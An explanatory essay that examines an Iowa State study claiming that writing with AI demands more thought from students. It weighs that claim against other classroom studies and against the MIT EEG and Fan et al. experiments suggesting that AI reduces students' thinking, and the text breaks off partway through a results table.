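# The Iowa State study of whether writing with AI demands more thought from students

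## How the study was done and what was reported

In 2026 Abram Anders, who teaches English at Iowa State University, and Emily Dux Speltz, a former doctoral student there, published a study of 38 undergraduates who had taken an experimental course on writing with artificial intelligence (AI). In the university's news release, *Writing with AI demands more thought from students, not less* (2026), Anders concluded that "AI-assisted writing demands more thought from students, not less". The main limit on this conclusion is that it rests on students' accounts of their own thinking or behaviour, given in a course that taught them a particular way of working with AI. Because all 38 had this training, their accounts cannot show how untrained students would have fared.

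Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text in reply to a prompt, which is the user's written request plus any instructions or background they add. The software builds its reply piece by piece from patterns in the large body of text its makers trained it on, which is why it can write fluently about things that are false. The reply depends heavily on the prompt. Iowa State University's *Iowa State writing class equips students for a world with AI* describes an exercise from the fifth week of the course, in which students typed "write a song about college" and compared the lyrics with those they got when they asked for punk rock or the style of Eminem. Anders then moved on to chain-of-thought prompting, where the user adds several examples and the reasoning behind them.

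Judging whether AI adds thought to writing or removes it requires an account of what that thought consists of. The standard account dates from 1981, when Linda Flower and John Hayes built a model of writing from recordings of people who talked aloud as they wrote. They divided the work into planning (finding ideas, ordering them and setting goals for the text), translating (putting ideas into sentences) and reviewing (rereading the text, judging it and changing it). The writer also monitors this work and decides when to switch activities. Psychologists call monitoring and directing one's own thinking metacognition. Flower and Hayes insisted that the activities do not follow a fixed order. A writer halfway through a sentence may see that the plan was wrong and go back to it.

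In Flower and Hayes's model, generative AI most obviously takes over the translating. Anders's position fits this well. In the release, Anders said that AI handles only "surface-level writing", while the student remains responsible for idea formation, judgment, revision strategy and quality control, which the model calls planning and reviewing. But the software doesn't enforce this division. Students can also use the same tools to brainstorm, suggest a structure and give feedback, as The Jerusalem Post noted in its report on the study, and so hand over a good part of the planning and reviewing. How much they keep is largely their choice, which is consistent with Anders and Dux Speltz's view that the biggest hurdle is students' assumptions about what writing is, and that the technology is a smaller problem.

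### Threshold concepts

The researchers framed their findings as threshold concepts. Jan Meyer and Ray Land introduced the term in a British research project on university teaching, for an idea that is hard to grasp at first and, once grasped, changes how a learner sees the whole subject. Hall, Romo and Wardle (2018), in *Teaching and Learning Threshold Concepts in a Writing Major*, list the properties that Meyer and Land gave such ideas. Threshold concepts are troublesome, because they may conflict with what the learner already believes and may require an unwanted change of identity. They are integrative, because the learner starts to see connections between things that had seemed separate. They are probably irreversible, because going back to the old view is difficult. They are also liminal (from the Latin for threshold), which means that the learner spends time in an uncomfortable in-between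 state, moving forward and slipping back.

This sets threshold concepts apart from other important ideas in a field. Hall and colleagues give the example that writing creates identities and ideologies. It is one of the threshold concepts in *Naming What We Know*, the 2015 book edited by Linda Adler-Kassner and Elizabeth Wardle that brought the approach into the study of writing. A teacher can ask a student to define "ideology" and mark the answer. It is harder to tell whether the student has absorbed the larger proposition and now looks differently at, say, a university's writing placement test.

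Anders and Dux Speltz propose three threshold concepts for writing with AI: it is a process of experiment, it needs human expertise, and it should strengthen the writer's agency, meaning control over what a text is for, what it says and which parts of the work to hand over. The worst difficulty with this framework is assessment. According to Hall and colleagues, a learner who has crossed a threshold begins to sound like an expert, but one who is stuck in the middle may mimic the language without understanding it. Written reflections are a natural place to look for learners who have crossed, but a poor way to tell them from the mimics, because reflections record how a student sounds. Hall and colleagues think it "likely impossible" to assess threshold concepts with quick before-and-after measures.

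Their own case suggests that students can be slow to cross a threshold. Wardle taught a final-year course for students completing a degree in writing and rhetoric, and asked them about the threshold concepts they had met. All of them had struggled. Mikael Romo, who became a co-author, seemed to have crossed several of the thresholds, but many of his classmates had not, even after an entire degree. A claim that students crossed three thresholds in one course looks ambitious by comparison. Students may well learn ideas about using a tool faster because they are smaller than ideas about the nature of writing, but that would also make them less like threshold concepts.

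### The course

"Artificial Intelligence and Writing" (ENGL 222X) first ran in the autumn of 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. Iowa State Daily's *ENGL 222x class equips students for a world full of AI* listed among the course's highlights learning to write effective prompts and to compose texts that "seamlessly integrate" AI-generated material. Dux Speltz, then a doctoral candidate in applied linguistics and technology, developed the curriculum with Anders over the summer, and they taught the first class together. They told the university's news service that they saw opportunities for research in the course, including studies of how people who use AI break up tasks and think about their work.

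Thirty-one students, from first-year undergraduates to graduate students, chose to enroll. Dux Speltz said some signed up because they "love AI"; others came because it worried them, like Hanna Burr, a graduate student in creative writing who feared for the value of a writer's skills. Both groups were curious enough to spend a semester on AI, which could affect the result. Hall and colleagues use Wardle's distinction between students inclined to explore a problem, who tolerate trial and error, and students inclined to get an answer quickly. A course of experiments with a new technology probably attracts more of the explorers, while a compulsory writing class would include many students who just want to finish the essay.

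The course's publicity may also have shaped students' expectations. Iowa State University's announcement for autumn 2023 included the line "Write a book with ChatGPT, generating hundreds of pages effortlessly". Anders later reported that students arrived believing that better tools should require less effort and that AI would do the work for them. No doubt many people believed that in 2023, but the announcement cannot have led students to expect more work. They found the work harder than they had expected, partly because they had expected it to be easy.

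Anders gives the fullest account of the course's structure in *New Study*, a newsletter post on an earlier article about the course. Each week for ten weeks, students did a "creative challenge", a structured exercise that practised one skill, such as writing prompts or catching errors in the software's output. One challenge had them get the software to produce deliberate falsehoods. Others dealt with ethics, and Anders and Dux Speltz wrote a prompt that makes any generative AI tool act as an ethics tutor. They put it online for anyone to use, Budlong (2024) reported in *Experimental AI course will return this fall*.

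In each challenge, students followed the same cycle, which the teachers called Plan, Iterate, Evaluate. They first drew on what they knew of a subject, set an objective and decided how they would judge the result. They then tried prompts, examined the output and refined the prompts, often using several tools in a chain. Finally, they assessed both the product and their process, and identified what to do again. The cycle clearly resembles Flower and Hayes's model, except that the middle stage now consists of exchanges with a machine instead of writing sentences.

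After the ten weeks, the teachers withdrew most of the support and the students took on projects of their own. One student made a piece of interactive fiction whose branching storylines ran to 85,000 words. Another posted 11 videos in two weeks and counted 200,000 views. Other projects included a tool to help farmers make decisions and a chatbot that conducted mock job interviews. The plan for the first class was for everyone to finish by presenting their project, explaining the strategies behind it and reflecting on the process. Few of the projects resemble the essay that most people picture when they read that students must think harder to write with AI. Designing a chatbot plainly calls for planning and testing, but it is less clear that a two-page response paper due the next morning demands the same.

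### What the researchers studied

The participants were 38 undergraduates from 22 majors, including engineering, business, the sciences and the humanities. Because there were fewer than two students per major on average, the study provides little evidence on whether, for example, engineers and historians had different experiences.

The study covered two separate classes a year apart, and each student took the course for a single semester. The Jerusalem Post places the course in fall 2023 and fall 2024, Anders describes it as "semester-long", and Budlong reported in January 2024, after the first class had ended, that the course would return in the autumn. The release states that the course followed the students "over the course of two semesters", and Dunya News' *Students expected AI to make writing easy* (2026) repeated this as "through two semesters". That wording suggests that researchers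 watched one group for an academic year, but they had only half that time to observe any change in a student's thinking.

The first class had 31 students, at least one of them a graduate student. If nearly all its undergraduates took part in the study, the second class contributed only about ten of the 38 participants. If the second class was as large as the first, many students from the two classes did not take part. The Jerusalem Post gives no breakdown by year. The number who did not take part matters a little, because students who let researchers use their coursework may well be the ones who liked the course.

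The study's material was the students' own writing about their work. Students completed the assignments, reflected on the process and, according to the release, "documented how their thinking changed". Anders and Dux Speltz then analysed the reflections that followed the exercises and the final projects. One student wrote, "I had to learn how to think about my thinking." This kind of evidence is usual in research on teaching and is useful for some purposes. A reflection can show a change of attitude that test scores would not, and a teacher who has watched the student work is well placed to understand what the student wrote.

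Analysing students' reflections has familiar weaknesses. Researchers normally code such texts by labelling passages, grouping the labels into themes and checking whether a second reader would label the passages the same way. Neither The Jerusalem Post nor Dunya News explains how Anders and Dux Speltz did this, whether they started with the three concepts in mind or drew them from the texts, or whether anyone who had not taught the course checked the labels. An outside check matters more than usual here because the people who analysed the reflections had designed the course. The students were also writing for teachers who were openly enthusiastic about the technology. Anders told the university's news service in 2023 that she was, on the whole, "on the side of a technology optimist". The students also had to document how their thinking changed, which tends to lead people to conclude that it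 did.

The design is also somewhat circular. For ten weeks the students practised planning, iterating and evaluating, and afterwards they described writing with AI in those terms. Anders held much the same view before there were any results, telling Iowa State University's news service during the first autumn's class that good use of AI calls for "a more rigorous conception of your intention". The conclusion may still be right, since teachers often form a correct view of a thing by teaching it. But the reflections are weaker confirmation than they would be if the students had reached the same view without being led towards it. We can safely conclude only that the students learned the lesson and could put it in their own words.

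The study in *Computers and Composition* is the second that Anders and Dux Speltz have drawn from the course. Their 2025 article in *Computers & Education: Artificial Intelligence* also reported on 38 undergraduates from 22 majors, almost certainly the same people, so the two publications should not count as independent findings. In the earlier article, they introduced a questionnaire on students' confidence in using AI and reported a reliability (Cronbach's α) of .94 to .96. This measure approaches 1 when people who score high on one item also score high on the rest. The high values show that the items are consistent with one another, but not that the confident students were skilled or that they thought more than before.

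Anders quotes a student from the earlier article who said, "What used to take me hours was now taking me minutes". That is hard to square with the later headline. The minutes may have been more demanding than the hours, but there is no way to know without some measure of effort. At least for that student, AI had removed a great deal of some kind of work.

### From the journal to the newspapers

The paper *Threshold concepts for writing with AI* appeared online in May 2026. Iowa State University issued a release on June 15 under the headline "more thought from students, not less". In its summary, the university said the research "upends the idea that AI simplifies writing" and shows that AI "raises the cognitive stakes". Anders made a milder claim later in the release: "Writing with AI doesn't take the work out of writing. It changes it." The two claims differ because work can change without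 increasing. A student who used to spend an evening finding words and now spends it checking a machine's words may be thinking about as much as before.

News reports differed in the same way. Two days after the release, Dunya News, a Pakistani broadcaster, reported that the technology "shifts the demands of writing rather than reducing them", which is close to the milder version, though it also carried Anders's stronger quotation. At the start of July, the Jerusalem Post wrote that students "may need to think more carefully" and that their effort may move towards planning, evaluating, revising and deciding how much to delegate.

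The Jerusalem Post also added a condition that has since become part of how people describe the finding. AI is not necessarily a threat to academic integrity, the newspaper wrote, "but only when students are trained to prompt it and use it effectively". It did not attribute this claim to Anders or Dux Speltz. The claim also concerns honesty rather than thinking, and a student who is well trained in prompting can still cheat. Testing whether the condition applies to thinking would require a comparison group of similar students who used AI without taking the course. Neither the newspaper's report nor Anders's summary of the earlier article mentions one.

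The Jerusalem Post was careful on other points. It reported that the study was about how students described changes in their own thinking, and that the researchers do not claim AI made the students better writers. It also reported that the researchers acknowledge more studies are needed to find out whether those changes last and whether they lead to stronger writing or better academic performance.

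## The case that writing with AI takes more thought

Anders and Dux Speltz's case rests only partly on what their students wrote. If AI supplies the sentences, the writer still has to plan and review. Both were already hard, and AI makes reviewing harder. When students write their own sentences, confused thinking usually produces confused sentences, which they can notice on rereading. AI produces smooth sentences whether or not the content is any good, so students lose that clue and have to examine the content directly.

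This argument applies only to writers who care about the result. A student who pastes an assignment into ChatGPT and submits whatever comes back has done almost no thinking. So the most defensible claim is that writing well with AI takes a lot of thought. The three threshold concepts are best read as describing what that thought involves.

### Writing with AI is experimental

Students began the course expecting that a single request would get them the text they wanted. They soon found, as Anders told Budlong, that anyone who settles for the first result gets "mediocre outputs". The exercise with the song about college suggests why. A short prompt leaves nearly everything open, including the song's style and point, and the software fills the gaps with whatever is most typical. Students can fix this by being more specific, but they often don't know what to specify until they see a bad version.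 Someone who reads a cheerful song about roommates may realise only then that they wanted a bitter one about debt.

The writer also cannot predict what a given wording will produce. The same prompt can give different results each time it is used, and Budlong reported that each tool the class used needed its own prompting techniques. The writer therefore has to try a prompt, look at the result and try again, which is why Anders and Dux Speltz call the process experimental.

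The Jerusalem Post lists a prompt competition among the exercises. In a contest, students can compare several people's prompts and ask which differences in wording led to better output. A student working alone sees one disappointing result and may blame the software. Anders also had students compare notes after using the tools, since there wasn't time for everyone to try every tool. They found that the chatbots had different strengths and started choosing different ones for different tasks.

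By the final projects, at least some students were working this way without being told to. One described going through five versions of a project, each fixing a few bugs and adding a few features. Another started with a script, used a prompt to divide the story into scenes and describe how each should look, put the descriptions into an image generator and assembled the results in editing software. Something can go wrong at every step, and the student finds out that a scene description was too vague only when the picture comes out wrong.

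Trial and error works best when failures are easy to see. One student in the first class, a farmer who had never programmed, built a mobile app to support sustainable farming. "We were blown away by that," Dux Speltz told Budlong. A farmer who can't judge code by reading it can still tell when a button does nothing, and can tell from experience when advice about crops is silly. A weak argument in an essay is harder to notice, and more attempts won't help a writer who can't tell which one is better. A student can also rerun a prompt until something acceptable turns up, which takes time but very little thought. So experimenting doesn't guarantee more thinking unless the student has some standard to judge the results by.

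### It needs human expertise

Writers have to judge AI output against their own knowledge. Many people first use a chatbot like a search engine, typing a question and taking the answer. According to The Jerusalem Post, the students who succeeded learned to give it context and correct it, and the output improved when they used their own expertise.

The newspaper's best example is a journalism student who wanted help with leads. A lead is the opening of a news story, and it conventionally gives the most important facts in a sentence or two. ChatGPT helped somewhat, but what it wrote didn't follow the expected structure or the rules of journalism. If a city council voted to close a library, for example, a reporter would begin with the vote and the date of the closure. A chatbot with no further guidance might begin by saying that libraries have long been at the heart of their communities, which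 wouldn't work as a lead because it leaves out the news.

The student then gave the AI the rules for writing a lead and asked it to respond to a lead they had written themselves. This time the feedback was more useful.

The example supports Anders and Dux Speltz well. The student had to know what a lead is to see that the first attempts were wrong, and a student without that knowledge would probably have accepted them. The student then had to put the rules into words, which is harder than following them by habit. They still wrote the lead themselves and decided which of the comments to accept. All this seems unlikely to have taken less thought than writing a lead and handing it in.

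But the student both supplied the rules and switched from asking for a lead to asking for comments on one, and we don't know which change improved the result more. A student who has the rules can save them, paste them in each time and have ChatGPT write every lead, so most of the thinking happens once. But to get feedback on their own work, the student has to write a new draft each time. If the rules alone were enough to get good leads, expertise would make AI more useful without making the student think more in the long run.

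### The fluency trap

The journalism student spotted a problem of form, which is fairly easy for someone who knows the form. Factual errors are harder to spot because readers take polished prose for sound content, a habit that might be called the fluency trap. The habit works tolerably well with human authors, since a person who writes clearly and confidently about the causes of a war has usually read something about it. It stops working with generative AI, which writes just as clearly when its facts are wrong.

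Anders and Dux Speltz designed "Create a Fluent Hallucination" to break this habit. Students had to get the software to produce plausible hallucinations (falsehoods that AI presents as fact), including made-up events and invented sources. Because they had asked for the falsehoods, they knew the text was false and could see that it read as well as anything true. The exercise also made them consider what makes a lie convincing, such as an exact date or a reference to a journal that sounds real. Careful readers should look up these details, and students who have just faked some are more likely to remember to do so.

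The exercise is clever, but detecting errors in normal use is a different task, because the student in the exercise knows where the falsehood is. A student who asks for help with a history essay may get 20 correct statements and one wrong one, with no hint about which is wrong. Knowing that any of them could be wrong is a reason to check all 21, but that takes knowledge of the subject or a lot of patience.

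Fluent writing can hide weaknesses other than factual errors. In *Rethinking AI in writing pedagogy*, Hyland draws on five studies that compared essays by ChatGPT with essays by students. ChatGPT's essays were very fluent and coherent but weaker in rhetorical depth, stance (how writers show where they stand on their claims) and engagement (how they address and involve readers). Such an essay might contain no false statements and still make no argument. Hyland suggests teaching students to notice these weaknesses by having them compare AI texts with human ones and revise AI drafts. Both exercises fit Anders and Dux Speltz's view that the writer has to supply the judgment.

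One example from the first class points the other way. In the fifth week, Hanna Burr, the graduate student who had worried about the value of a writer's skills, told Iowa State University's news service that AI needs guidance and clear instructions, which is the lesson the course set out to teach. But Burr also said that AI could supply "the most relevant, credible sources about a topic", with short summaries, in 20 seconds, while searching Google Scholar might take hours. Deciding which sources are relevant and credible is a large part of the thinking in research. Burr may well have checked the lists carefully, and a graduate student is better placed to do that than a first-year undergraduate. Even so, Burr presented this as a gain in efficiency, and people are likely to fall into the fluency trap when they read a list of plausible sources with tidy summaries.

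### It should extend the writer's agency

Students' initial beliefs about control differed. Some expected AI to do the work for them, while many others, Anders reports, thought it "unethical" to use AI for learning at all. Both views assume that using AI means handing over the work. Under the third threshold concept, the writer instead decides, for each part of the work, whether to do it or delegate it.

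The "AI Ethics Tutor" exercise made students talk with a chatbot about the ethics of using AI. Students pasted a prompt, which Anders gives in full in *Ethical Academic Use of AI*, into whichever chatbot they liked. In it, the teachers tell the chatbot to act as an encouraging tutor and ask one question at a time. It should first ask whether the student wants to discuss policies, risks, using AI for learning, or ethical choices, then find out the student's level and what they already know. It mustn't give immediate answers, but should ask leading questions, offer hints when the student struggles and, near the end, have the student explain the idea in their own words.

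The prompt also contains a study guide with scenarios. In one, a student relies heavily on AI to gather information, form arguments and draft sections for a major project. The student cites everything correctly and then realises how little intellectual effort they put in. The guide asks where the line falls between using resources efficiently and undermining one's own learning. Anders and Dux Speltz were plainly aware in 2023 that AI could reduce thought as well as demand it, and that a student could put in less thought without breaking any rule.

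Students told the teachers that the activity was engaging and that they preferred it to a lecture, though this doesn't show that they learned more from it. The activity sometimes failed when a conversation grew too long for the software or when the student or the chatbot wandered off topic, and Anders advises restarting and entering the prompt again. The exercise also illustrates the point about agency, because a chatbot normally answers questions, but here a page of instructions made it ask them and left the student to answer. Whoever writes the instructions, in this case the teachers, has a large say in who does the thinking.

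The Jerusalem Post describes another exercise in which the students designed their own AI assistant, deciding which parts of a process a human should handle and which AI could support. Someone designing an assistant for laboratory reports, for example, would first have to list what goes into a report, from recording measurements to explaining an odd result. They might let the assistant check the units and format but keep the explanation for themselves, because they think explaining the result is the point of doing the experiment. People who write reports from habit never have to make such a list. This exercise is perhaps the course's clearest example of AI creating a need for thought that wasn't there before.

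Some students divided the work with AI in ways that left them with plenty to do. One felt that they were a good writer whose sentences lacked variety, and asked AI for suggestions based on their own writing, with examples. In the interview with Iowa State University's news service, Anders contrasted this with a request to "fix my writing". Another student said afterwards that they had gained "a better sense of my skills as a writer", which included knowing what they couldn't write.

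The trouble with the third concept, that AI should extend the writer's agency, is that it is a claim about what writers ought to want. The claim that writing with AI takes experiment and expertise is about how to get good results, and a student who ignores it will tend to get worse ones. But a student who only wants a passing grade can reject the third concept without penalty, at least until someone asks them about the essay. The argument that AI demands more thought depends heavily on this concept, because students who accept it have a reason to check and plan even when nobody would notice if they didn't.

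### What the 2025 article adds

In their 2025 article, which almost certainly draws on the same students, Anders and Dux Speltz discuss the course in terms of self-regulated learning, a theory of how learners set goals, track their progress and adjust what they do. Their cycle of planning, iterating and evaluating adapts this theory to work with AI.

Anders says students need to develop three kinds of AI literacy together. Functional literacy means knowing how the tools work, which one to choose and how to prompt it. Critical and ethical literacy covers checking output, recognising bias and deciding when not to use AI. Creative literacy means using AI to develop ideas without giving up one's own vision. The three should be taught together because a student with only functional literacy could easily get convincing text out of ChatGPT but would struggle to judge whether to believe it.

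The article's questionnaire measured students' confidence in all three, and also in using AI within their own discipline. It could show how much their confidence changed during the course, but Anders's summary gives no before-and-after scores. Even a large rise would be hard to interpret, since people who have fallen into the fluency trap also feel confident.

The difficulties students reported are more informative. Outputs stayed unpredictable, repeated refinement was exhausting, and students wanted to do more than their expertise allowed. These findings are easier to believe because they are unflattering things to report about one's own course. They fit the claim that writing with AI is hard work, but they also suggest that some of the work was drudgery. Repeatedly prompting a chatbot to keep a character's name consistent takes effort, but not the kind most teachers hope for.

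### Reports from other classrooms

The most useful independent report comes from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. In *Conceptualising and cultivating Critical GAI Literacy in doctoral academic writing*, Ou, Khuder and colleagues (2024) studied 60 doctoral students who encountered ChatGPT in a course on academic writing. Most of them wrote in English as a second language. The course was compulsory, so they hadn't signed up out of curiosity about AI. It was also pass/fail, and students passed by completing the assignments, so they had less reason to write what their teachers wanted to hear.

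The students first spent 25 minutes writing a short text, such as an abstract, without help. After a 15-minute talk on prompting, ethics and university policy, they had 15 minutes to improve the text with ChatGPT, and then discussed the results in groups. Later they wrote reflections. The researchers collected the prompts as well as the reflections, so they didn't have to rely entirely on students' accounts of what they did.

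The researchers analysed 142 prompts from 51 students' records. In 104 of these, the student asked ChatGPT to change the text directly, often with a request as vague as making it "more readable". Another 30 asked for feedback, and only five asked for new content. Everyone in the exercise had already written something, so the low number of requests for content is little evidence of how students use ChatGPT when they have not started writing.

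Of the 51 students, 39 wrote a second prompt and 29 a third. Second prompts often repeated the first with small changes, but the requests grew more specific as the exchange went on. One student asked for "less bombastic language". Another had ChatGPT raise the tone, then lower it, and finally asked for something between the two revisions. This looks a lot like the experimental process that Anders and Dux Speltz describe, in which writers discover what they want by rejecting what they get. But Ou and colleagues found that students still lacked the precise language to say what they wanted, and 12 of the 51 stopped after a single prompt.

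In their reflections, 46 of the 60 students reported a better understanding of prompting. Some had concluded, like the journalism student in Iowa, that asking for feedback on one's own text works better than asking for new text. Another advised breaking the text into small parts, limiting how much ChatGPT may change and keeping only what is better than the original. As in Iowa, a few had started out believing that using AI was a form of plagiarism, and at least one changed their mind during the course. The study had no second round of prompting to test whether the students had improved, so the only evidence that they did is their own reports.

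One doctoral student thought that people might "spend way too much time crafting suitable prompts" when they could do the work themselves in the same time. Ou and colleagues agree that good prompting may not save much time. The Iowa student, however, found that AI cut hours of work to minutes. Both students could easily be right. A scientist revising an abstract for a journal has to approve every word, so a faster draft saves little time, while a task with looser standards leaves more room for savings. If so, the amount of thought depends at least as much on how exacting the task is as on whether the writer uses AI. The doctoral student's complaint also suggests a limit to the case, since many people will either give up AI or stop making the effort if using it is as much work as writing unaided.

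Paul Fyfe, who teaches English at North Carolina State University, ran an experiment with undergraduates before ChatGPT existed and described it in *How to cheat on your final paper* (2022). The students had to "cheat" by weaving text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, into their final essay. They then revealed which parts the software had written and reflected on the experience. Several found writing this way harder than writing the essay themselves. But GPT-2 could only continue a piece of text and was bad at staying on a subject, so much of the students' effort went into making its output fit an argument. The experiment shows that a poor tool can add work, but the result may not apply to better ones.

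The Swedish and American reports make it less likely that the Iowa students' experience was limited to one enthusiastic class. Together, though, the three reports are not quite as strong as three independent confirmations, because Ou and colleagues built their teaching on the same theory of self-regulated learning and the teachers in all three cases required students to reflect on what they had done. Having to write about their thinking will make students do some thinking about it, whatever tool they have used.

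### Whether one course is enough

Hall and colleagues argue that students can't adequately grapple with threshold concepts about writing in a single course or assignment. They base this on Mikael Romo's progress through a degree. One concept Romo grasped was that the way people assess writing shapes how they teach it. Romo first met the ideas in classes and kept encountering them in practice while tutoring other students in the university's writing centre, and the classes and tutoring reinforced each other over time. Romo was unusually persistent, so other students could need even longer.

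This evidence is no stronger than the evidence it challenges. Hall and colleagues looked back on one successful student's education and acknowledge that they can't generalise from it. Anders and Dux Speltz could also reply that they set out to identify the ideas students need, and that these can be the right ideas even if some students finished the course without fully absorbing them.

A better reply is that some of the ideas in the course may be what Hall and colleagues call core concepts, the more easily taught building blocks of a subject. The ideas that AI can be fluent but wrong and that prompting takes several attempts both look like core concepts. A student can grasp the first in an afternoon by getting an AI to produce a fluent hallucination, and a teacher can test it by handing out a polished text with errors. If these are only core concepts, Anders and Dux Speltz have given them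 too grand a name, but students can learn them in a semester and they still require writers to think.

Agency is different because accepting it requires a student to care about being the author of a text even when a machine could produce an acceptable one. For some students, that would mean changing how they see themselves and what they think coursework is for. Hall and colleagues would expect this change to be slow and to include relapses, especially in other courses where the teacher doesn't ask how the student used AI. Their objection is therefore strongest against agency, the concept on which the case for more thought most depends.

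## The case that AI reduces the thinking students do

The case that AI demands more thought depends on students choosing to plan and check their work. The opposing case is that most won't, less because of their character than because people avoid mental effort when something else can do the work. Generative AI can do a large part of almost any writing task in seconds.

Supporters of this view have some evidence that Anders and Dux Speltz lack. Two research teams compared students who wrote with ChatGPT to students who wrote without it, and recorded what the students did as well as what they said. A third team surveyed students about their habits. None of the three gave students anything like ten weeks of training, so their results are about more ordinary use of AI.

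### Why students hand over the effort

Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) explain the mechanism in full in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*. They start from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, effortless thinking, which is enough for 2 + 2, and slow thinking, which people need for 17 × 24. Slow thinking is tiring, so people avoid it when they already have a plausible answer. One way to avoid it is cognitive offloading, handing part of a mental task to a tool or another person. Shopping lists and satellite navigation are everyday examples, and most offloading of this sort is sensible.

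Offloading does more harm when the effort was the purpose of the task. A teacher who sets an essay on the causes of the First World War wants the student to weigh the causes and does not need another essay on the subject. Psychologists use the term "desirable difficulties" for work, such as testing oneself or taking notes, that is slow and often uncomfortable but makes learning last. These difficulties feel like obstacles, so a student who removes them is likely to feel that the work is going well.

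Fluent AI output can further reduce the thinking students do. Fan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness*, argue that people reason more carefully when something feels difficult, and that students who rely heavily on AI may seldom have that feeling. The argument that AI demands more thought also starts from its fluency. Both arguments could be correct, because reviewing a text properly may take more thought than before, and fewer students may do it.

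Trust in AI adds to the problem. Research on automation bias shows that people often accept the output of a system that seems competent, even when it conflicts with what they know. Each time they accept an answer without trouble, they have less reason to check the next one.

Choudhuri and colleagues point out that delegating work to AI can be a rational response to a system that rewards efficiency and rarely penalises shallow work. A student need not be unusually lazy to let ChatGPT write the least interesting essay when they have three deadlines in a week and their teachers grade only the finished text. The worry is that if this becomes routine, students will get less practice at the tasks they delegate, find them harder to do alone and so delegate them more, which Choudhuri and colleagues call a "cognitive debt cycle".

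The mechanism is plausible, but it doesn't prove that AI reduces the thinking students do, because people also often choose difficult things. The student in Iowa who went through five versions of a project could have stopped after the first. Evidence is needed to determine whether students with access to AI usually keep working as that student did.

### Brain activity during essay writing

The experiment that attracted the most attention came from the MIT Media Lab. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people while they wrote short essays. The participants were split into three groups of 18. One group could use only ChatGPT, another could use only a search engine, and the third had no tools. Each participant wrote three essays in separate sessions under the same conditions. According to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT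 Change Your Brain Activity?*, the participants came from universities around Boston and had 20 minutes for each essay, on questions from a US college admissions test such as "should we always think before we speak?"

The participants wore electroencephalography (EEG) caps, with electrodes that pick up tiny changes in voltage at the scalp. The researchers used these signals to estimate connectivity, a statistical measure of how closely activity at one electrode is related to activity at another. They estimated it separately for slower and faster brain rhythms, known as frequency bands. Overall, they reported the strongest connectivity in people who wrote without tools, less in those who used a search engine and the least in those who used ChatGPT.

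The participants' behaviour seemed to support the same conclusion. ChatGPT users had trouble quoting from essays they had finished minutes earlier and were the least likely to consider the essays their own.

Eighteen participants came back for a fourth session, in which they switched conditions and wrote again on a topic they had already covered. Connectivity rose in those who switched from ChatGPT to writing alone, but it didn't reach the level of people who had worked without tools from the start. Kosmyna and colleagues took this as a sign of "cognitive debt", the idea that saving effort now does harm later. Connectivity also rose in those who switched from writing alone to using ChatGPT. Adam Green, a neuroscientist at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that this increase was the opposite of what one might expect.

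### What EEG can and cannot show

EEG can show that people's brain activity differed between conditions. It has an advantage over the written reflections in the Iowa State study because it records this activity while people write, so it doesn't depend on what they remember or are willing to admit.

Measuring brain activity can't show what anyone was thinking, or whether the thinking was any good. Kosmyna told Scientific American that more brain activity might mean deeper engagement with a task, but might also mean inefficient thinking or overload. Learner drivers, for example, have to concentrate on every gear change, but that doesn't mean they drive better.

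Another difficulty is that the groups were doing different things. A ChatGPT user spends some of the 20 minutes typing requests and reading replies, while someone without tools spends it composing, so their brain signals would probably differ. The researchers acknowledge on the project page for *Your Brain on ChatGPT* that they did not divide the task into parts such as generating ideas and writing. So even if connectivity were a good measure of thought, the results couldn't show whether ChatGPT users planned less or merely composed fewer sentences. In Anders's view, composing sentences is the part students can safely hand over.

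Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, praise the dataset but question much of what Kosmyna and colleagues concluded from it. One problem is that the MIT analysis defined a "significant connection" as a link between two electrodes that was significantly stronger in one group than in another. Counting such links shows which group had the stronger link more often, but a group with a low count needn't have had weak brain activity overall. The ranking was also less consistent than the study's summary suggests, since in the beta band, one of the faster rhythms, ChatGPT users had more significant connections than people writing alone.

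The number of statistical tests is another concern. Kosmyna and colleagues allowed for up to 1,000 analyses of the EEG data. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests would produce about 50 false positives even if the tools made no difference. The MIT team said they corrected for multiple comparisons, but Stanković and colleagues could not tell from the paper how consistently they had done so.

They also calculated that a study of this design needs about 159 participants, roughly three times as many as this one had. That figure assumes a medium-sized effect and a 95% chance of detecting it, which is stricter than the 80% many researchers accept. A smaller study can still detect a large effect, so the objection does not invalidate the results from the first three sessions, but it is much more serious for the fourth.

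That session had only 18 people, divided between two conditions. Practice could explain some of the differences because the topics were familiar, but no group repeated a topic with the same tool, so the size of that effect is unknown. The former ChatGPT users were also writing without tools in the laboratory for the first time, while the group that outperformed them had already done so repeatedly. Stanković and colleagues also found that the paper contradicts itself about who remembered more. In the results, the former ChatGPT users quoted their essays more accurately than the people who had switched to ChatGPT, but the discussion states the reverse. These problems make the evidence for a lasting debt very weak.

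The difference in recall during the earlier sessions is more convincing, though it may mean less than it seems. Remembering a sentence word for word isn't the same as understanding an argument. Stanković and colleagues also note that search engine users could quote their essays about as well as people who had no tools, which they see as evidence against the idea that the debt grows with the amount of help. A simpler explanation is that both groups had to compose their own sentences, which many ChatGPT users presumably did not. People are bad at quoting text they didn't write, and they may be right to feel that it isn't theirs.

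The experiment may support a modest version of the case, that students who let ChatGPT compose their text come away with a weaker grasp of it. The time limit may have exaggerated this effect, since participants complained of being rushed and may have relied on ChatGPT more than they otherwise would. But students who start an essay the night before it is due face similar time pressure.

Kosmyna has been more cautious than many who have cited the study. She told Scientific American that it can't show whether habitual chatbot use changes how people think in the long term. The project page describes the study as preliminary.

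### Better essays without more learning

Fan and colleagues ran an experiment that is less dramatic but easier to interpret. They randomly assigned 117 university students, all working in English as a second language, to four groups. The students first spent two hours reading about AI and two approaches to teaching, and wrote an essay on what education might look like in 2035. They then had an hour to revise it.

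The groups differed only in the help they had during this last hour. Thirty students revised alone, 35 could consult ChatGPT and 25 could chat online with an expert in academic writing. The other 27 had checklist tools that gave feedback on things such as grammar, originality and structure. The researchers had set up ChatGPT to give advice and not to write the essay.

| Help with revision | Students | ChatGPT group's extra gain in essay score |
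|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 1.97 points |
| Human expert | 25 | 2.12 points |
| Checklist tools | 27 | 2.20 points |

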